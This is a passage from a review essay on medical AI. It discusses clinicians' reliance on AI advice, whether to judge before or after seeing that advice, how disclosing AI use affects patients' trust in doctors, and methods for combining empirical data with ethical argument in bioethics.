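| Negative | 5 | Difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| No explicit effect | 6 | Explanations using examples or highlighted features, displays of the AI's uncertainty |

Making people think seems to work better than giving them more to read, but the evidence is thin. The examples of cognitive forcing come from one experiment, and those of second opinions from two. The negative group includes circumstances such as task difficulty, which are not remedies. Nearly all the participants were novices. Qazi and colleagues provide better evidence about clinicians. They found that warning cues improved physicians' diagnostic scores when some of the advice was wrong.

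Healthcare studies have found more benefit from explanations. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty, of which 38 reported benefits such as better accuracy or easier interpretation and 22 reported extra mental effort or over-reliance, so some must have reported both. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because explanations that make people defer to the AI more often also make them more accurate when the AI is usually right.

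### Should the AI's advice come before or after the clinician's judgement?

Hanhart and Zohar want trainees to record their own reading before they see the AI's. A supervisor would settle disagreements, and the patient would benefit from both readings. They argue that a clinician who hasn't made her own estimate has nothing to compare with the system's. They accept that this won't work in emergencies where minutes matter, or in screening programs without a specialist.

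In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked through written cases and were randomly assigned to have access to an AI either from the start or only after answering without it. The AI was a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its assessment with the physician's. Those who could use it from the start scored 85% on average. The other group averaged 75% using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and 82% after consulting the AI.

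The three-point difference between the orders wasn't significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Hanhart and Zohar conclude that recording one's own judgement first works as well as seeing the AI's advice first. But the interval doesn't rule out a real disadvantage to recording it first, and physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial measured total scores, so it doesn't show which order made physicians better at rejecting wrong advice.

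Physicians who see the advice first may do better only because they follow it more. That would fit Xu's results, and following the advice more would help whenever the AI is more accurate than the physician, as GPT-4 seems to have been here. In the earlier example of two radiologists reading 200 films, correct advice could fix three times as many mistakes as wrong advice could cause. A rule that made readers 10 percentage points less likely to accept the correct advice would have to make them 30 points more likely to resist the wrong advice to break even.

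The trial also revealed a practical problem with deciding first. Physicians who did so pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but judging by the transcripts, it seems not to have always done so. Its second opinion may therefore have partly reflected the physician's own. Hospitals can avoid this by having clinicians record their judgement where the AI can't read it until it has produced its own.

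### What makers and hospitals still owe

A hospital can't meet its duty to protect patients just by buying software that provides explanations with its advice. The argument's fourth step might still hold for a particular explanation if clinicians who see it catch more errors, but the hospital or the maker needs to test this with both correct and incorrect advice. Without evidence that the explanation helps, the hospital should look for safeguards that depend less on one clinician's alertness, such as a second reader or regular checks of the software's results.

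The evidence also bears on who should be blamed for errors. Strong and colleagues found 13 papers in which the clinician remains responsible for decisions made with AI. In Jabbour's study, explanations did little to help clinicians with errors that were visible in the explanations themselves. A hospital that blamed one of these clinicians for missing such an error, because the explanation gave her a chance to see it, would be holding her to a standard that most of her colleagues might also fail.

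The duty to let people contest a decision still applies, but it requires a different kind of explanation, one that shows what the system actually used to produce its output. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Such an explanation might improve a radiologist's accuracy but still mislead a patient who tried to challenge the result. The highlighted bones did little to help clinicians with individual cases, but an investigator comparing fifty of those films might have found the fault.

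Respect for the patient also remains a reason to give her an explanation, though not necessarily of the algorithm. Her doctor can tell her how often the program is right about people like her, what it leaves out, and why he recommends acting on its result. If nobody knows why it gave her a high score, he should tell her that too. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review that found that the ethical demand for transparency is greater for high-risk interventions than for low-risk screening. This makes sense as a matter of respect, since a patient facing surgery has more at stake, but it makes less sense as a safety rule, because a heat map is no better at revealing errors when the stakes are higher.

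Makers should also disclose known weaknesses, even if the warning barely changes how much individual users trust the system. A hospital that learns its x-ray software performs poorly on portable films can stop using it on them, whether or not its radiologists remember the warning from their training. Hanhart and Zohar would also have hospitals ask, before they buy, what a clinician can do if she doubts a particular result. If the software gives her only its conclusion, the hospital may have to provide earlier films, a colleague to consult and the time to use them.

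## Does clinicians' use of AI weaken patients' trust in them?

Patients whose x-rays go through AI software usually see only the doctor. Whether they come back, admit how much they drink or take their tablets depends partly on whether they trust that doctor. Hatherley warns that medical AI could produce a "deficit of trust" between doctors and patients if it outperforms doctors so clearly that they have to defer to it. Patients would then depend on something that, in Hatherley's view, they can rely on but not trust. If AI instead becomes one more tool, like a stethoscope, Hatherley expects little effect, because patients will still be trusting the doctor's judgement.

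### A worse relationship or a less trusting patient?

Hatherley thinks trust between doctor and patient matters for two reasons. It has value in itself, because a sick person is vulnerable, which gives the doctor power and an obligation to use it for the patient's good. It is also useful, because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and follow their treatment. The predicted deficit in trust therefore involves a moral claim, that the relationship would be worse, and an empirical claim, that patients would trust their doctors less and so be less willing to do these things.

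Either claim could be true without the other. Take Brendan, whose pain Dr Smith has treated for 15 years. If she starts copying a program's recommendations without telling him, he will trust her as much as before, but something has arguably gone wrong in their relationship. If she instead tells him she uses a program to check for drug interactions, he might trust her less, even though she is treating him as carefully as ever.

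Dr Smith's deference to a program is also not enough to support the moral claim. She may defer because she wants Brendan to get the right drug, and that is the good will Baier thought trust depends on. He would then depend less on her expertise but just as much on her concern for him. The relationship would suffer more if she could no longer tell him why she recommended the drug, or if her clinic cut his appointments to five minutes because the program now made the diagnoses.

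### The reliability gap

Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, agree with Hatherley that AI itself can't be trusted, but they expect using AI to make trust in the doctor more necessary. They describe a "reliability gap" that arises when a system is too opaque for either the patient or the doctor to check its reliability independently. The patient then has to rely on the doctor to vouch for it.

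They apply three of the computational reliabilists' grounds (validation, robustness and track record) to three systems. The first system highlights suspicious areas of skin. A dermatologist can look at the same mole and see why the system flagged it, so there is little or no gap, and her patient may think better of her for using it. The second system predicts how a patient's Alzheimer's disease will progress. A doctor can judge whether the prediction is plausible, but won't learn whether it was accurate until years later.

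The third is a psychotherapy chatbot that a doctor recommends. The doctor can check little more than whether its replies make sense. Buhr and colleagues expect patients to blame the doctor if the chatbot does badly. If it does well, they may credit her with a good recommendation, but they may also come to prefer the chatbot to her. In *Trust Over Time*, Onder, Rudra and colleagues add that a patient can reasonably trust a clinician in advance because of her role and evident good will, while it usually becomes clear only afterwards whether an AI system was right about that patient.

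This theory is less opposed to Hatherley's than it first appears, because patients might need to trust their doctors more while coming to trust them less. Buhr and colleagues themselves suspect that AI will eventually damage the doctor-patient relationship.

Needing to trust a doctor also doesn't give a patient a reason to trust her. Dr Smith's kindness isn't evidence that a dementia forecast is accurate, and if she has no such evidence herself, Brendan's trust in her can't make up for the lack of it. But he could trust her to tell him honestly how much she knows about the forecast, which is easier for her than guaranteeing a program she can't check.

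### What happens when people hear that a doctor uses AI?

Experiments can test the empirical claim by describing the same doctor to different people and changing only what they hear about AI. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) told 1,762 Americans about "Doctor M", who has average experience in treating their illness. One group heard nothing about AI. Others heard that Doctor M uses AI such as ChatGPT not at all, moderately, or extensively.

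In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements didn't mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

*More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* (Jiang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 2,790 people in China imagined seeing a family doctor about a persistent headache. In one version, the doctor rejected AI and relied on his own experience. In the other six, he used either a general-purpose or a medical language model and gave it a small, medium or large role. Participants then rated a single statement, that they were willing to continue being treated by this doctor.

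All three experiments measured willingness to see the doctor, but on different scales, so the table shows each drop as a percentage of its scale's full range.

| Experiment | Comparison | The doctor's use of AI | Fall in willingness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reis and colleagues | AI not mentioned | Administration | 7% |
| | | Diagnosis | 11% |
| | | Treatment | 12% |
| Chen and Cui | AI not mentioned | Moderate | 16% |
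| | | Extensive | 20% |
| Chen and Cui | Doctor doesn't use AI | Moderate | 29% |
| | | Extensive | 33% |
| Jiang and colleagues, general model | Doctor rejects AI | Organises records | 12% |
| | | Gives advice that the doctor checks | 13% |
| | | Makes a plan that the doctor follows completely | 30% |
| Jiang and colleagues, medical model | Doctor rejects AI | Highlights abnormal findings | 6% |
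| | | Gives advice that the doctor checks | 9% |
| | | Makes a plan that the doctor follows completely | 21% |

Chen and Cui's participants also had less trust in a doctor who used AI, both as a professional and as a person. In the advertisements, the doctor's trustworthiness rating dropped from 3.88 out of 5 to between 3.61 and 3.66, a small effect (Cohen's *d* of 0.26 to 0.32). Participants rated doctors who used AI as less empathic even when the doctors used it only for administration.

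The Chinese results fit Hatherley's condition fairly well, since by far the largest falls came when the doctor handed the decision to AI. The smaller falls are harder to interpret because the comparison was with a doctor who openly rejected AI. In the American experiment, saying that Doctor M didn't use AI raised willingness by 13% of the scale compared with not mentioning AI. If Chinese participants reacted similarly, a doctor whose AI only organised records might have scored no lower than one who never mentioned AI.

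The medical model did better than the general one at each level, but the label may not be the only reason. At the lowest level, for example, the general model sorted records while the medical model flagged abnormal findings, which a patient might find more useful.

### The type of help and its timing

People who read only one sentence about AI have to guess how the doctor uses it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that described the AI's role in more detail. In these experiments, with 489 and 570 people in Germany, each participant imagined four visits to an eye doctor, for example for a detached retina or a glaucoma check. The doctor used no AI, AI that highlighted features of the retinal images, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis.

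In the first experiment, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Highlighting made no significant difference, but the suggested diagnosis lowered trust. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor assessed the case independently before looking at the AI's output.

| What the doctor did | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
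| --- | --- | --- |
| Used no AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Saw the highlighting together with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Judged first, then saw the highlighting | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Saw the suggested diagnosis together with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Judged first, then saw the suggested diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Trust in the doctor again fell when AI suggested a diagnosis, but not if the doctor had made a judgment first. Highlighting by the AI raised trust above the level for a doctor who didn't use AI. This is evidence against a general rule that any use of AI lowers trust in a doctor, and it agrees with Hatherley's view that AI used as a mere tool would do little harm to trust.

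Participants' comments help explain the pattern. Many worried that doctors would rely too much on the AI and be biased by its wrong suggestions. The experiments with clinicians suggest that these worries were justified, although it isn't settled whether doctors make better decisions overall when they judge a case before seeing the AI's suggestion.

Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than their trust did. It wasn't significantly lower than without AI, even when the doctor saw the AI's suggested diagnosis together with the images. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every imaginary visit ended with a worrying result that needed action, so participants may have decided to follow the advice as a precaution, whatever they thought of the doctor. Participants might have reacted differently if told that their eyes were fine.

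### What patients want to know

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked which facts about AI increase patients' trust. They showed 340 American patients 16 pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat, and asked which device in each pair the patients would trust more. By varying the labels, the researchers could estimate how much each piece of information changed the probability that patients would choose a device.

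| Information on the label | Change in probability of trust, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Regulatory approval | +19.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | +16.6 |
| The patient's own health professional verifies the results | +15.5 |
| Benefit compared with usual care | +14.1 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing rather than having to opt out | +9.0 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 |
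| External rather than internal validation | +2.8 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety checks | +0.1 (not significant) |

Every label described an AI device, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning AI lowers trust. It also measured trust in the device rather than in a doctor. But regulatory approval had the largest effect on trust, so patients seem willing to rely partly on an institution to vouch for the device. This suggests that the doctor needn't fill the reliability gap alone. Hatherley deliberately leaves trust in institutions aside.

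As the bottom of the table shows, patients' choices barely depended on whether developers had tested a system on patients from outside their own data, even though such testing is among the better clues to how the system will perform elsewhere. A company could win more trust by printing an expert's endorsement than by running that test.

### Strangers and imaginary illnesses

Brendan has known Dr Smith for 15 years, whereas participants in these experiments read only a few lines about their doctor. Schaffernak and colleagues chose unfamiliar doctors so that people's feelings about their own doctors wouldn't affect the results. The experiments therefore show how a doctor's use of AI affects first impressions. After years of good care, one remark about software might hardly affect a patient's trust. But Brendan's trust might suffer more than a new patient's if he discovered that Dr Smith had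 been following a program for years without telling him.

Most participants also had little reason to picture themselves as seriously ill, since their average age was about 25 in the German experiments and 30 in the Chinese one. People with a frightening diagnosis might care more about accuracy and less about who provides it, or they might want a human even more. The type of illness may matter too. *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* (Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter, 2024) surveyed 1,183 people in German-speaking countries and found that ratings of a doctor supported by AI differed sharply between psychiatry and the other three specialties covered.

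Some evidence comes from actual patients, but it concerns their own use of chatbots. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* describes patients who checked a chatbot's answers against their physicians' explanations and trusted it more when the two agreed. These patients used the doctor to judge the AI, much as Buhr and colleagues' theory would suggest. This doesn't show that they would have been happy for the doctor to consult the chatbot.

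Fewer patients may leave a real family doctor than say they would in an imaginary choice, because leaving means finding another doctor and explaining everything again. Attitudes may also change as people use AI more, since the loss of trust was smaller among Chen and Cui's participants who used it often. A better test would follow the patients of the same doctors before and after a clinic introduced AI and record whether they kept appointments, disclosed sensitive information and took their medicine.

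### Should doctors tell patients?

Even if hearing about AI makes patients trust their doctor less, that is a poor reason for a clinic not to tell them, because the trust it would preserve depends on their not knowing how the doctor reached a decision. Saying nothing leaves a patient's objection unanswered and stops her from acting on it, for example by asking for a second opinion or refusing AI-assisted care.

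The strongest practical argument for not telling patients about AI is that some may stay away if they know. Based on the Swedish breast screening trial, screening 1,000 women with cancer would detect 805 cases with AI support and 738 without it. If learning about the AI led one in twelve of these women to skip screening, the gain would disappear. That would be a serious harm, but none of these experiments shows that it would happen. A clinic that feared it could tell women both that it uses AI and that AI support helps find more cancers.

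Individual doctors have a different incentive to keep quiet about using AI. According to Chen and Cui's figures, a doctor who mentions using AI attracts fewer patients than one who says nothing, and a doctor who advertises not using it attracts the most, even if AI would improve that doctor's diagnoses. Where disclosure is voluntary, doctors who disclose their use of AI may lose patients to those who use it and say nothing. A disclosure rule that applied to all doctors would remove this disadvantage.

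A rule requiring doctors to disclose their use of AI needn't cover every piece of software. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, which concerns heart care, an AI developer pointed out that doctors don't announce when they have looked something up in a book. One patient was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved". Others wanted to know why the clinic used AI and whether anyone had certified it. Hatherley's distinction between a tool and an authority suggests that, at a minimum, doctors should tell patients when a system's output could decide their diagnosis or treatment, and answer questions about any other software they use.

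Whether a loss of trust counts against using AI depends on why patients lose it. If they lose trust because their doctor follows a program's plan without examining it, they may have noticed a real danger, and the clinic should change how the doctor works. If they think a doctor cares less because software handles her paperwork, she could explain that the software gives her more time with them, if that is true. If a patient understands that the AI is more accurate but still wants a person to decide, her doctor can respect that choice about her own care and still use the AI with other patients.

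Clinics could also regain trust through what they tell patients, whether or not it is true. "I looked at your scan before the software did" would reassure many of Schaffernak's participants, and "your doctor checks every result" was among the most effective messages on Zhu's labels. Even when a doctor does check every result, patients may think this protects them more than it does, since clinicians in experiments often agreed with wrong advice from AI. Before making either claim, a clinic should find out how many of the software's mistakes its doctors catch.

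## How can facts about reliance support claims about what people ought to do?

A clinic shouldn't tell patients that their doctor checks every result until it knows how many of the software's mistakes its doctors catch. Researchers can count the mistakes that doctors catch, but the count can't establish that the clinic owes its patients an accurate account. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality moved from what is the case to what ought to be done without explaining the step. To reach a conclusion about what ought to be done, an argument needs at least one normative premise, meaning one about what is right, owed or worth having.

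### An argument with a missing premise

The experiments in which clinicians accepted wrong advice suggest an argument about how hospitals should use AI:

1. Clinicians who see an AI system's advice before judging a case themselves often accept wrong advice.
2. Hospitals owe patients protection from errors that are foreseeable and avoidable.
3. Hospitals could have clinicians record their own judgement before the advice appears.
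4. So hospitals ought to change the order.

| Premise | Can an experiment test it? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Clinicians often accept wrong advice | Yes, by planting errors in the advice and recording what clinicians decide |
| 2. Hospitals owe patients protection | No, although a survey can show how many people agree |
| 3. A different order is feasible | Partly, because a trial can measure the extra minutes per film but not how many minutes are reasonable |

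Someone who thought that hospitals owed their patients nothing could accept premises 1 and 3 and reject the conclusion. The argument also needs another factual premise, that judging first would prevent more harm than it caused. If clinicians make the same mistakes in either order, changing the order doesn't avoid them, and the experiments on the order of advice haven't settled whether they do.

That premise is partly factual and partly a value judgment. Suppose a trial finds that, for every 10,000 films, radiologists who judge first miss 20 fewer cases of pneumonia but give 50 more healthy patients antibiotics. Although they make 30 more mistakes in total, the hospital should still change the order if missing a pneumonia is more than two and a half times as bad as giving a needless course of antibiotics. Somebody has to decide how the two harms compare, because the trial measures only how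 often each occurs.

Facts can also undermine a claim about what people ought to do. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, start from the traditional view that people are morally responsible only for what they can know about and control. If experiments show that most radiologists can't tell when the software is wrong, a hospital can't fairly blame them for every error they let through. Most people already accept that blame requires knowledge, which the experiments don't prove, so the remaining question is whether radiologists can recognize the software's errors.

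Policy-makers sometimes leave out the normative premise. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, give the example of the United Kingdom's fertility regulator, which seems to have opposed sex selection for non-medical reasons because of public opinion alone. A regulator could argue that it ought to follow the public on such questions, but then it would have to explain why, and whether it would follow the public on everything else.

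### Working between principles and data

Empirical bioethics combines data about people's conduct or views with ethical argument. A survey of 200 researchers in twelve European countries, *The use of empirical research in bioethics*, found that 78% thought empirical research valuable for normative analysis, but only 28.5% thought there were clear methods for integrating the two.

*The Vagueness of Integrating the Empirical and the Normative* (Wangmo, Provoost and Mihailov, 2023) cites a review that identified 32 methods for combining empirical findings with ethical reasoning. In dialogical methods, researchers and participants work out a conclusion together. In consultative methods, researchers collect people's views and then do the ethical reasoning themselves.

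The best-known consultative method is reflective equilibrium, in which a researcher adjusts principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. For x-ray software, it might go like this:

1. The researcher starts with a principle, such as "whoever signs the report is responsible for every mistake in it".
2. She interviews radiologists and patients. Most of them don't blame a radiologist who missed a pneumonia on a film that the software had labelled "no review needed".
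3. The principle and the judgement conflict, so she asks which has better support. The radiologists may be excusing themselves, but the patients have no such motive.
4. She revises the principle to say that whoever signs is responsible for mistakes they had a fair chance to catch.
5. She tries the new principle on other cases and revises again if it gives implausible answers.

This is narrow reflective equilibrium. Wide reflective equilibrium also includes moral theories and relevant facts, such as how often radiologists catch errors when they do open the film.

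The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that adjusting principles to fit people's judgements may produce only "a reshuffling of moral prejudices". If radiologists and patients both excuse the radiologist because doctors have taught everyone to excuse doctors, fitting the principle to their judgement builds the same mistake into the principle. The method also has no rule for how much an interview should count against a theory, so two careful researchers could reach different principles from the same transcripts.

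Ives and Draper distinguish three kinds of bioethics. Philosophical bioethics would ask whether trust requires good will. Descriptive policy-oriented bioethics would ask what rules hospitals now have for AI and how staff follow them, while normative policy-oriented bioethics would ask what the rules should be. Ives and Draper think that, for the most part, only normative policy-oriented bioethics has to combine data with moral theory. To do this, they treat lay people's intuitions as a foundation and modify the usual rule that an interviewer shouldn't intervene. They then give theory and data equal weight and look for a practical compromise.

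The distinction helps researchers avoid surveys that their question doesn't need. But the kinds are harder to separate in the debate about trust, where philosophers themselves appeal to how sentences about trusting machines sound to ordinary speakers. Giving intuitions equal weight is also a moral decision. Intuitions about who deserves blame might merit equal weight, but intuitions about how often software fails don't, because records of its errors are better evidence.

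In what Frith calls a symbiotic approach, researchers use practice to correct theory as well as theory to correct practice. A researcher describes a practice, works out what existing principles require there, uses them to analyse the data, and extends the theory if it proves too crude, before saying what people should do. For example, one theory is that AI is acceptable as long as the clinician has the final say. In the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, every radiologist had the final say, but those looking at a single x-ray of a hand could check almost nothing. A researcher using this approach might conclude that a meaningful final say includes the means to check, and that the hospital should supply those means.

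Pragmatists go further. In *The false dichotomy between empirical and normative bioethics*, Racine and Cascio (2020) argue that the division itself is a mistake because it separates past and present moral experience from the theory that guides future conduct. If a hospital tried out the new reading order for three months, it might discover that its junior radiologists value the chance to think undisturbed, which nobody had mentioned during planning. It would then have learned something about what is worth wanting as well as about what works.

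That does happen, and it is a good reason to run pilots before writing policies. But the hospital still has to decide whether the juniors' experience is worth a longer queue. Wangmo and colleagues reply similarly to researchers who say that facts and values are inseparable in their projects. They say that claims about facts and claims about values can be intertwined throughout a study and still be different. Someone who doubts the hospital's new policy needs to know whether to dispute its figures or its priorities.

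### Experiments on moral judgement

Earp and colleagues describe a newer field, experimental philosophical bioethics, whose researchers use experiments to find out why people make the moral judgements they do. In the most common design, two groups read stories that differ in only one detail. If the groups judge the stories differently, that detail caused the difference. Earp and colleagues examine four ways of drawing moral conclusions from such results.

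| Strategy | Inference | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parsimony | If the people concerned consistently make a moral judgement, that counts somewhat in its favour | In judging whether a parent must donate tissue to a dying child, people cared more that only the parent could help than that the two were related |
| Debunking | If an irrelevant factor strongly influences a judgement, the judgement deserves less weight | People watching the same video of a child's finger-prick thought the child was in more pain if they had heard the name Samuel rather than Samantha |
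| Triangulation | If experts and lay people disagree, adjust one view or both until they cohere | Lay people tended to think that someone who has been deceived can still give consent, which medical law denies |
| Pluralism | If conflicting judgements have equally good support, they may deserve similar weight | People differed over which stage of dying should count as their own death, so perhaps each should choose |

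All four kinds of argument need a normative premise, and it is clearest in debunking arguments. In the finger-prick study, the empirical premise is that a child's apparent sex influences how much pain people think the child feels. The normative premise is that judgements influenced in this way are unreliable. Together, these premises give a reason to distrust the judgement that boys need more pain relief than girls for the same injury.

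A factor that looks irrelevant may stand in for one that matters. Earp and colleagues imagine a society whose members would rather save women than men. If the society had far too few women, this preference might reflect an attempt to correct the imbalance rather than prejudice. Similarly, Americans rated doctors who used AI only for paperwork as less empathic, perhaps because they dislike AI or because they take its use as a sign of a rushed clinic. Researchers could test which explanation is right by telling half the participants that appointments still last twenty minutes.

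A judgement can survive an attempt to debunk it and still be wrong. Lay people tend to say that a doctor "killed" a patient who wanted to live, but "let the patient die" if the patient wanted to die, whether the doctor acted or merely stopped treatment. Researchers suspected that medical ignorance explained this pattern, but doctors and medical students judged the cases in much the same way. Ignorance therefore isn't the explanation, although the judgement could still be wrong for another reason.

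Pluralism suits decisions that each patient can make separately, such as whether to have AI-assisted care. It helps less with the reading order, because a department can't easily run a different worklist to suit each patient's views about medicine.

These strategies also apply only in a limited way to research on reliance, because they start from people's moral judgements, which most reliance experiments don't record. A dermatologist who keeps a wrong diagnosis after seeing correct advice hasn't judged that dermatologists should do so. Even if every radiologist accepted wrong advice, that would be no reason to accept it. In moral arguments, data about reliance usually serve as premises about consequences or about what people can do, as in the argument about the reading order.

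### What researchers say they do

Wangmo and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between April 2020 and January 2021 about how they combine data with moral argument. They invited first authors from 85 publications; 24 agreed, and two more researchers joined by referral.

Many interviewees described going back and forth between theory and data, but became hesitant when explaining how. One called it "kind of the reflective equilibrium thing". Others relied on collaboration, and one saw no need for a specific method as long as philosophers and social scientists worked together. A third group said they integrated theory and data from the start. Wangmo and colleagues thought some of this group were mistaken, because the projects these interviewees described seemed purely theoretical or purely descriptive.

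One participant compared integration to "a particular opaque A.I." that takes in data and produces a conclusion, and said that people tend to justify the conclusion afterwards. Another described a "big leap" toward what is good to do. Some defended the vagueness of integration and thought a fixed method would restrict their thinking.

Wangmo and colleagues see advantages in flexibility but worry that it can hide a lack of understanding and let researchers rationalise conclusions they already held. The interviews may make the situation look worse than it is, because people often can't describe aloud how they reason, and one member of the team deliberately read the transcripts for hidden meanings. A researcher who explains their reasoning poorly in an interview may have argued clearly in the published paper.

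Still, the comparison with opaque AI is apt, and the ethicists are in the weaker position. A hospital can test an opaque x-ray program against confirmed diagnoses and use it if it does well. Researchers can't test moral conclusions this way because there are no confirmed answers to compare them with. Readers can only examine the argument, so the researcher has to write down its premises. A group of European scholars has proposed standards along these lines, asking researchers to state how they chose their theoretical position, justify their method of integration, and report how they carried it out.

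Researchers also disagree about how ambitious the aims of empirical bioethics should be. *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics* found some enthusiasm for using data as a source of new moral principles. This enthusiasm came more from hope about the field's potential than from experience, because most participants' own empirical work had aimed to describe facts and inform practical recommendations.

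### Turning people's agreement into a norm

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* is an attempt to reach conclusions about trust through expert agreement. Eighteen experts in fields including medicine, computer science and philosophy took part in a process that began with a three-day workshop in Lausanne in September 2022. They chose five cases, wrote them up in small groups, and then compared them:

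- software that reports normal chest x-rays without a radiologist
- a system that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care
- a website that tracks disease outbreaks
- a robotic hand brace that stroke patients control through brain signals
- a program that decides which patients receive extra care

For each case, the experts described the setting, the people involved, what shapes their attitudes, and the causes and effects of trust. Under causes, the framework covers what makes AI trustworthy, which is a question about the software. But the paper explains this as what makes AI trustworthy "in the eyes of those placing trust", which is a question about its users. For the outbreak website, for instance, the causes of trust include endorsement by authorities, which may well make people trust the website but doesn't make it more accurate.

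The experts' main recommendation is that institutions concentrate on using AI in a trustworthy way and stop trying to increase trust. This is good advice, and the best argument for it is that marketing can raise trust without improving anything, and some communities distrust health systems because those systems have treated them badly. That argument doesn't depend on how many experts agreed.

For example, hospitals across the United States used the program that allocated extra care when managing the care of more than 200 million people. The program used the past cost of patients' care to predict who would need help, so it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Together with the premise that equally sick people have an equal claim to care, this disparity implies that hospitals should not have trusted the program.

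The panel's agreement adds little to these reasons because people who might have disagreed were less likely to be included. The organisers invited some participants and chose others from submissions to a workshop on trust in AI, so, as the paper acknowledges, the process favoured people who already found the idea of trusting AI useful. Sixteen of the 18 participants worked in Europe, and the panel included no patients or nurses.

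*Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) analysed interviews with 18 patients, 14 physicians and 6 nurse coordinators about a program to predict how long patients with advanced heart failure would survive with an implanted heart pump. Participants cared most about whether the predictions were accurate and whether the program had been trained on data from relevant patients. Endorsement by trusted colleagues or doctors mattered less, and a few people based their judgement on faith or on a general distrust of prediction.

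Patients and physicians wanted to know where the data came from, and neither group worried much about being unable to follow the program's calculations. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues therefore distinguish "source explainability" from "functional explainability", and suggest that developers should offer information about the data in addition to, or perhaps instead of, technical explanations of the algorithm.

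A finding about what people want can reasonably support a conclusion about what developers should provide if we add that patients deciding about major surgery have a claim to the information they find important. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues come close to saying this when they connect their findings with a "right to know". This premise supports giving patients the information they ask for, but it doesn't justify withholding information they didn't ask for. For example, few patients would think to ask whether anyone had tested the program outside the hospitals that built it.

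Kostick-Quenet and colleagues also propose that finding the right level of trust should begin with users' own criteria. Developers could then report how their programs measure up to those criteria and to expert standards. Users' criteria are a weaker basis for deciding how much trust is right. Participants did not clearly separate how much they trusted the program from how much they should. Physicians disagreed about the accuracy they would require, giving thresholds from about 70% to over 90%. Even if they had all said 90%, a program that reached only 75% might be worth using if doctors' own predictions were right 60% of the time.

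The study's sample also limits what it can support. Of the 18 patients interviewed, 17 had already received a pump. People who refused one may have had quite different reasons for trusting or distrusting a prediction, and the study leaves out their criteria. Physicians in the interviews complained of the same gap in such programs, which learn only from patients who received a pump and so can't show what would have happened to those who declined or whom the doctors turned down.

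Kostick-Quenet and colleagues say their findings challenge the assumption that patients will blindly trust a program because their doctors endorse it. The interviews show that patients don't want to trust a program this way. But the questions were hypothetical, as the researchers acknowledge, so someone would have to watch patients use the program to learn whether they trust it blindly in practice.

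### When the norm is clear but the facts are missing

In other work, the moral aim is fairly clear, but it is uncertain whether a proposal would achieve it. In *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) draw on psychology to argue that designers of medical software should build screens that nudge clinicians to think critically, because clinicians are prone to automation bias, to anchoring on the first figure they see, and to looking for evidence that confirms it. For example, a program that estimates a patient's chance of surviving a year after treatment might ask the physician to list other evidence that supports or contradicts the estimate.

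Kostick-Quenet and Gerke borrow the procedure of value-sensitive design. Designers first identify the values at stake and how to balance them, then observe how current practices affect the outcomes people care about, and finally build features that serve those values. For AI, others have added continued monitoring after release. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke recognise that somebody has to choose the values, and they want patients, clinicians and others to have a say as well as developers.

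However, they do make one choice for everyone by suggesting that reflection is likely to be a goal in all clinical decisions involving AI, because it helps to avoid over-reliance. They describe both over-reliance and under-reliance as harmful, but the design examples address only over-reliance. Asking dermatologists to think of more reasons to doubt the AI would hardly have helped those who kept their wrong answers in 90% of the cases where the AI was right.

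If reflection is valuable because it leads to better diagnoses, designers should drop a checklist meant to prompt it wherever the checklist makes diagnoses worse. But reflection might instead be valuable because patients deserve a doctor who can explain a decision in her own words. In that case, a small loss of accuracy might be acceptable, and researchers should measure whether the checklist improves doctors' explanations. Designers can't define failure without saying which reason applies. The evidence Kostick-Quenet and Gerke cite for screens that prompt reflection comes largely from online political discussion and privacy settings, and they rightly call for clinical trials.

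Herzog, Blank and Stahl (2024), in *Towards trustworthy medical AI ecosystems*, work in the opposite direction and begin with an account of trust. They agree with the sceptics that software has no motives, and ask instead whether the people in the medical AI ecosystem (the network of companies, hospitals, universities and regulators around the technology) deserve trust. To deserve it, they argue, these people need to be honest about their intentions, responsive to the fact that others are counting on them, competent, and aware of the limits of their competence.

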